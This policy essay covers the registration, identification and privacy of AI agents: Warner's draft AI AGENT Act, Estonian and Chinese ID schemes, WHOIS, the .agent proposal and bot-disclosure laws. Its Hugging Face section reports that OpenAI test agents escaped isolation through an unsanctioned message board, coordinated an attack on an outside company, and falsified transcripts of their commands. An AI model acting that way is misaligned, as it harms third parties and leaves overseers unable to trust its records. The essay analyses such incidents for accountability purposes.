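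The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) gives users of a large platform the right to appoint an agent to shop, post and manage settings for them. The agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent uses the platform's interface. A provider is any entity that operates or offers such agents, expressly including a user who runs one for themselves, so the draft covers the self-run agents that Chan and colleagues left for later. The FTC may let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, which would make registration easy for hobbyists but do little to keep out dishonest ones.

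Platforms may refuse an agent if its provider hasn't registered, if it repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or if the customer has withdrawn consent. They may also refuse one that fails their security standards, but must then report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time (provisionally 14 days) to fix the problem. The provider can appeal.

The draft AI AGENT Act requires providers to register but says only that platforms "may" refuse unregistered agents, whereas KYC rules require banks to check their customers' identities. But *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, states that only registered agents shall be able to access large platforms. The draft also covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, which leaves out most shops and forums.

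Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser. The bill assumes that agents will use a separate interface, where platforms can apply special security rules. There is less reason to register an agent that can use the same interface as customers. The agent interface may still be faster and more reliable, which could be reason enough for honest users to register.

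Under Senator Warner's bill, the FTC could deregister a provider whose agents break their duties, which include keeping real-time records of their actions. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that reliable records of what an agent did and why are possible yet, but thinks the bill could still be useful if it pushes companies to develop them.

### Crossing borders

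Other countries are building their own schemes. Estonia plans to give AI assistants personal identification codes (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). Estonians who want an agent to deal with a public service must currently let it use their whole digital identity. A separate code would let the state limit and trace what the agent does, so the scheme is as much about restricting permissions as about finding a defendant.

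In June 2026, China published a national standard for connecting AI agents. It has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and aims to create a single identity system for all agents, according to Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer in China that verifies each person once and links their agents to them. Each agent needs a deliberate step to register its cryptographic key, but sub-agents that share a parent's connection to its tools inherit the link. Users would not have to register hundreds of short-lived copies, but those copies would have no links of their own.

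None of these schemes appears to recognise the others' IDs. Warner's draft has no provision for foreign registrations, so an Estonian agent's provider would have to register with the FTC as well. Stan and Cao report no arrangement for foreign IDs in Estonia or China. The EU's eIDAS regulation requires member countries to accept one another's approved electronic identity schemes, but it covers only people and organisations, so an agent's Estonian code would not automatically be recognised in France.

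Cars cross borders more easily because governments have agreed on rules for them. Under the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic, a member country accepts a visiting car's home registration, so the driver doesn't have to register it again at each border. The car carries its own plate, a sign showing its home country and a registration certificate.

Bank payments rely less on treaties. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards that most countries have committed to follow, including a rule that information about the payer and the recipient should travel with a cross-border transfer. A bank that handles a payment for a foreign bank generally relies on the foreign bank's checks on its customers, so it must vet the foreign bank.

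Agent IDs would need some similar agreement about whose registers to trust. Such agreements can lead operators to choose the most lenient register. In shipping, countries accept ships that fly one another's flags, and many owners register wherever the terms are cheapest or least demanding. An agent's operator could switch registers in minutes. But if countries didn't recognize one another's registers at all, an honest operator would need a separate registration for each country, while the ticket seller could still use foreign services that don't check IDs.

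### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test case because the agents belonged to a known company. OpenAI was testing hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. The attack began on 11 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own.

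An ID on the agents' traffic might have told Hugging Face whom to call on the first day, which would have helped because the attack lasted longer than that. But the agents were breaking in, and intruders don't have to show an ID. OpenAI had also meant to keep them in a closed environment, so it had little reason to give them IDs for dealing with outsiders.

Instance IDs would have given investigators limited help in working out what happened. OpenAI already had transcripts of individual runs, and the investigators' main difficulty was the amount of material. Links between parent and child instances would have missed much of the collaboration, because agents from separate runs met on the message board and gave one another work. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received assignments originating with a single coordinating agent.

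The agents also worked out how to make the transcripts show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. An investigator with a correct ID and a false record would find the right agent but be misled about what it did. To prevent this, the deployer would have to keep the records somewhere the agent can't alter them.

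If someone had launched the same attack with open-weight agents on rented servers, no developer could have searched its logs and come forward. The agents would probably have carried no IDs, since their operator would have had no reason to register them. Investigators would have had to start with the cloud provider's customer records, if the provider had checked who its customers were.

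## Privacy and anonymity, compared with WHOIS and California's bot law

Most agents will never be part of an investigation, but the services they deal with could still see and store their IDs. How much those services could learn depends largely on whether they all see the same ID.

Suppose Jane has an agent that orders her medicine, books her flights and applies for jobs. If it shows the same identifier everywhere, the pharmacy, the airline and the recruiter can compare records and work out that they are dealing with the same person, even if none of them knows her name. With 20 services, 190 pairs could do this. Once one service learns her name, it can tell the others. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across websites. They add that a long-running agent could reveal a lot about its user's preferences, and that advertisers or political campaigns might then try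 to influence the agent.

An agent can also reveal why its user is doing something. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing what they told an agent to find. The instructions might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. A licence plate doesn't reveal the reasons for a trip. The price limit alone could cost the traveller money, since an airline that knows they will pay $600 has little reason to offer them a seat for $450.

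A service often needs much less than this. Flanagan points out that a shop can confirm that an agent has permission to spend $100 without learning who gave that permission. But services might ask for more because it is available. Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach more information to IDs once they exist, for instance if certain patterns of activity turn out to predict abuse. Services might then rank users by those patterns and unfairly turn some users away.

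### Automatic plate readers

Licence plates used to reveal little about where people went, because somebody had to stand by the road and write down the numbers. Cameras can now read every passing plate and store the time and place. Police forces can also search one another's records.

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, had searched a network of more than 83,000 cameras run by the company Flock Safety to find a woman who had had an abortion. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The office's records later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

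The federal limits on who may look up a car's owner didn't prevent this, because they restrict what the state register discloses, not what a camera on a public road records. The deputies already knew who they were looking for and wanted to know where she had been.

An agent ID that never changes would have the same weakness, even if the registry never disclosed a name. It would also be cheaper to track, because a service can store the IDs it receives without buying a camera.

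### A different identifier for each counterparty

Hadfield and colleagues describe a workshop design that uses "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers", which are meant to avoid this. They don't explain how the identifiers would vary, but the term comes from login systems, where "pairwise" means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user.

Once Jane had registered her agent with the third-party registry, the agent would show one identifier to the pharmacy and another to the airline. In OpenID Connect, a common login standard, a login provider can create such identifiers by hashing the service's name, the user's account number and a secret value together. The result is always the same for a given user and service, so the pharmacy can recognise a returning customer. But nobody without the secret can tell that the pharmacy's identifier and the airline's belong to the same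 agent.

A pharmacy that wanted to know more could ask the registry for part of the agent's "profile", which Jane would have registered in advance. If the agent cheated the pharmacy, the pharmacy would have to go to court to learn Jane's name.

This would stop services from linking Jane's activities by comparing identifiers, and a thief who stole the pharmacy's records could not use the identifier to find her elsewhere. But two shops could still match their records if the agent gave both the same delivery address or card number. The profile could also reveal what the identifier hides. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that it might include the agent's intent, a high-level description of what it is trying to achieve, which is close to what worries Flanagan. An agent could withhold its intent, but a business could then refuse to serve it.

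Pairwise identifiers also make it harder to stop a bad agent. If an agent spammed several forums, each forum would report a different identifier, so no forum could tell the others which agent to block. Only the registry could see that all the reports were about one agent, so somebody would have to make it responsible for collecting them.

The registry would therefore hold most of the remaining risk. An attacker might steal its records, a government might demand them, or an employee might look up a former partner. Chan and colleagues raise the first two dangers for any deployer that keeps a database linking IDs to user accounts. Keeping names and identifiers with separate organisations would make theft harder, because a thief would have to break into both, but it would do less against a government that can order both to hand over their records. A state that runs the identity system itself,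 as in China's scheme, may be able to identify users without requesting records from another organisation.

If businesses check IDs by querying the registry at every transaction, as Arbel and colleagues propose, the registry can record every business Jane's agent deals with. Short-lived credentials would reveal less to the registry.

### WHOIS, a public register of website owners

Domain names once had a much more open register, like a car register that any passer-by could search. WHOIS began in 1982 as a directory for users of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and became the way to look up who owned a domain name. From 1999 ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, required the companies that sell them to collect and publish owners' contact details. Anyone could type in a domain and see the owner's name, postal address, phone number and email address.

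Many WHOIS contact details were wrong. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 5% of domains ending in .com, .net and .org had patently false contact data, such as a phone number of all nines. It reported 45 of the errors to ICANN, and 33 were still uncorrected a month later. In a 2010 study for ICANN, the research organisation NORC applied a stricter test, checking whether the address worked, whether the named owner had a connection to it, and whether that person confirmed owning the domain. Only 23% of records passed every check, though about twice as many passed a slightly looser version. Domain sellers had little reason to check addresses, because customers paid the same fee whether or not theirs was real.

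Honest owners also had reasons to hide their details, because publishing a home address attracted spam and sometimes harassment. Proxy services put their own details in the register in place of the owner's. By 2010, at least 18% of domains under the largest endings used a proxy or a similar privacy service, according to another NORC study.

When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, ICANN let domain sellers remove personal details from public WHOIS records. Interisle, a consulting firm, found in 2021 that the public could not identify the owners of 86.5% of domains, up from about 24% before the change. It estimated that sellers had redacted about five times as many records as the GDPR required, partly because they also redacted companies' details, which the regulation doesn't protect.

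People who need a domain owner's details now have to ask for them. Since November 2023, ICANN has run a service that forwards requests to the company that sold the domain, if that company has chosen to take part. The company weighs the request against the owner's privacy and decides whether to answer. If the domain uses a proxy, the company may provide only the proxy's details. EU law is stricter in that NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires member states to make domain sellers reply to legitimate requests within 72 hours.

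Investigators lost speed and the ability to link domains. Someone who registered 300 phishing sites might have given the same invented email address for all of them. The address didn't reveal who the person was, but a search for it found the other 299 sites. Investigators valued this linking, which is also what makes a shared identifier bad for privacy. In a 2021 survey of 277 people who work on online abuse, two industry groups found that the loss of WHOIS data was still impeding investigations.

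An agent registry could preserve some of this. If a court ordered it to identify one agent, it could also search for every other identifier belonging to the same principal, which is difficult with domains because their records are spread across many sellers. But because agents act so quickly, the registry would need to answer in far less than 72 hours.

### The .agent proposal

The Agent Community Foundation wants to use the domain system to register agents. It planned to apply to ICANN by August 2026 to run a new domain ending, .agent, for names such as support.acme.agent. Agent Community's *Why agents need names* argues that people can learn who is accountable for an agent from a readable name but can learn nothing from a random string.

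Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair and an adviser to the project, calls its approach "Know Your Agent", after the banking rules. Dyson describes ICANN as fairly laissez-faire about who registers a name, and expects the foundation to be stricter. The foundation would set rules on transparency and liability. Dyson would also like it to require insurance, because an insurer that stands to lose money has a reason to judge an agent carefully. Insurance would address the main weakness of WHOIS, which was that those who collected registrants' details lost nothing if the details were false.

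A permanent public name suits a customer-service agent that a company wants people to recognise, but it would suit Jane's agent badly because every service would see the same name. Registration would also be voluntary, so a dishonest operator could use another domain ending or no domain. Dyson hoped for a decision on .agent in 2027. If another applicant wins, it might set looser rules.

### California's BOT Act

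Some laws require software to disclose that it is software, but not whose it is. That disclosure can help someone who wants to know whether a stranger they are chatting with online is human, but it is almost useless to someone an agent has cheated, who usually wants to know whom to sue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), often called the BOT Act, is the best-known law of this kind and took effect in July 2019. It covers online accounts where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. It forbids using such a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the Act.

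The intent requirement makes the ban narrow. Suppose a shop's bot calls itself Jenny, hides that it is software, and truthfully says a pair of shoes costs $80. The shop has misled the customer about what Jenny is, but arguably not about the shoes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, an essay that mostly praises the Act, says the legislature could have made it clearer whether the Act has one intent requirement or two.

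California's bot law creates no register and imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms. Its ban applies "online", which the law defines as any public-facing website or app. The essay says the law applies to platforms with at least 10 million monthly US users, but that figure appears only in the definition of "online platform".

California's bot law doesn't specify a penalty either. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair-competition law. ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, thought courts were unlikely to let individuals sue under the bot law. It noted that the state expected to spend only tens of thousands of dollars on investigating and prosecuting violations, less than the cost of one full-time lawyer. Stricke (2020), in *People v. Robots*, proposed using unfair-competition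 and fraud claims instead, and thought they were most likely to succeed in commercial cases.

California appears never to have brought a public case under the Act. The Act may still have led some businesses to label their bots. But a prosecutor who suspects an unlabelled bot has to find its operator and then prove what the operator intended, and the Act doesn't help with finding the operator.

### Unmasking human speakers

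A bot law can also threaten anonymous speech when it requires finding an account's operator. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, imagine a Twitter account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician. The politician suspects that it is a bot and complains to a prosecutor, who can investigate only by pursuing whoever is behind the account. If that is a person, they must come forward to prove they are human, and the politician may learn the name of a critic who has broken no law.

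The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), a digital rights group, made a similar objection to the draft bill. The draft covered all bots and gave platforms 72 hours to decide whether a reported account was a bot that they should label or remove. EFF warned that people would report accounts they disliked, and that bot-detection software could wrongly flag disabled people who dictate their posts.

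The legislature narrowed the bill and removed the platforms' duty, and EFF welcomed the result. EFF accepted that a label alone doesn't reveal anyone's identity, but said platforms might have asked people to verify their identity to contest a label. A contractor for Discord, a chat platform, has since used identity documents in a similar way, to review appeals about users' ages. In October 2025 Discord said that a breach at the contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' documents.

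One reply is that people can prove they are human without revealing who they are. A platform or a trusted third party could check someone once and then vouch for them. Lamo and Calo considered this, but noted that no such system existed and that a prosecutor wouldn't have to accept its verification. A legislature could fix the second problem by requiring prosecutors to accept it. Lamo and Calo recommend that any bot law include a way for people to show they are complying without giving up their anonymity, and they suggest penalties for falsely reporting someone as a bot to silence them.

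Courts already give anonymous speakers some protection. In defamation cases, many follow *Dendrite*, a New Jersey decision that requires the plaintiff to try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for every part of the claim. The court then weighs the harm on each side. A similar test could govern requests to an agent registry, so that suspicion alone would not be enough to get a name.

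In 2025, California lawmakers tried to widen the Act with a bill that would have required nearly all bots that people could mistake for humans to identify themselves, with civil penalties for violations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, answered free-speech objections by arguing that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules and that the output of generative AI is less closely tied to a human speaker. That is a reasonable defence of labelling bots, but it doesn't help a person mistaken for one. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) stalled in committee that August.

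Mistaking a person for a bot is harder to correct now than in 2019, when Lamo and Calo could still say that people can show they are human by holding a conversation. Agent IDs could make such mistakes more common, because a forum that turns away agents without ID has to distinguish those agents from its human visitors. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that this could create friction for people. Slowing unidentified visitors down instead of refusing them would avoid most of the problem.

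### Later disclosure laws

Newer laws mostly drop the need to prove an intent to deceive. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require the systems to disclose who is using them. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaching it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

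US legislators have concentrated on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California's companion chatbot law lets people harmed by a violation sue, which makes it easier to enforce than the BOT Act.

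From January 2027, California will also require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI chatbot and to offer a clear way to reach a human, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). A customer on a bank's website already knows whose chatbot it is, so a label saying that it is AI is enough. But when an outside agent contacts the bank, the bank may well guess that it is software and still not know who sent it.

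These laws regulate companies that are easy to find, so enforcing them rarely requires unmasking an operator, but they can still affect users' anonymity. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's governor signed an amendment in September 2026 adding independent child-safety audits and age verification to the state's companion-chatbot law. When the age checks begin in July 2027, adults may have to prove their age to use a chatbot, even if it has already disclosed that it isn't human.
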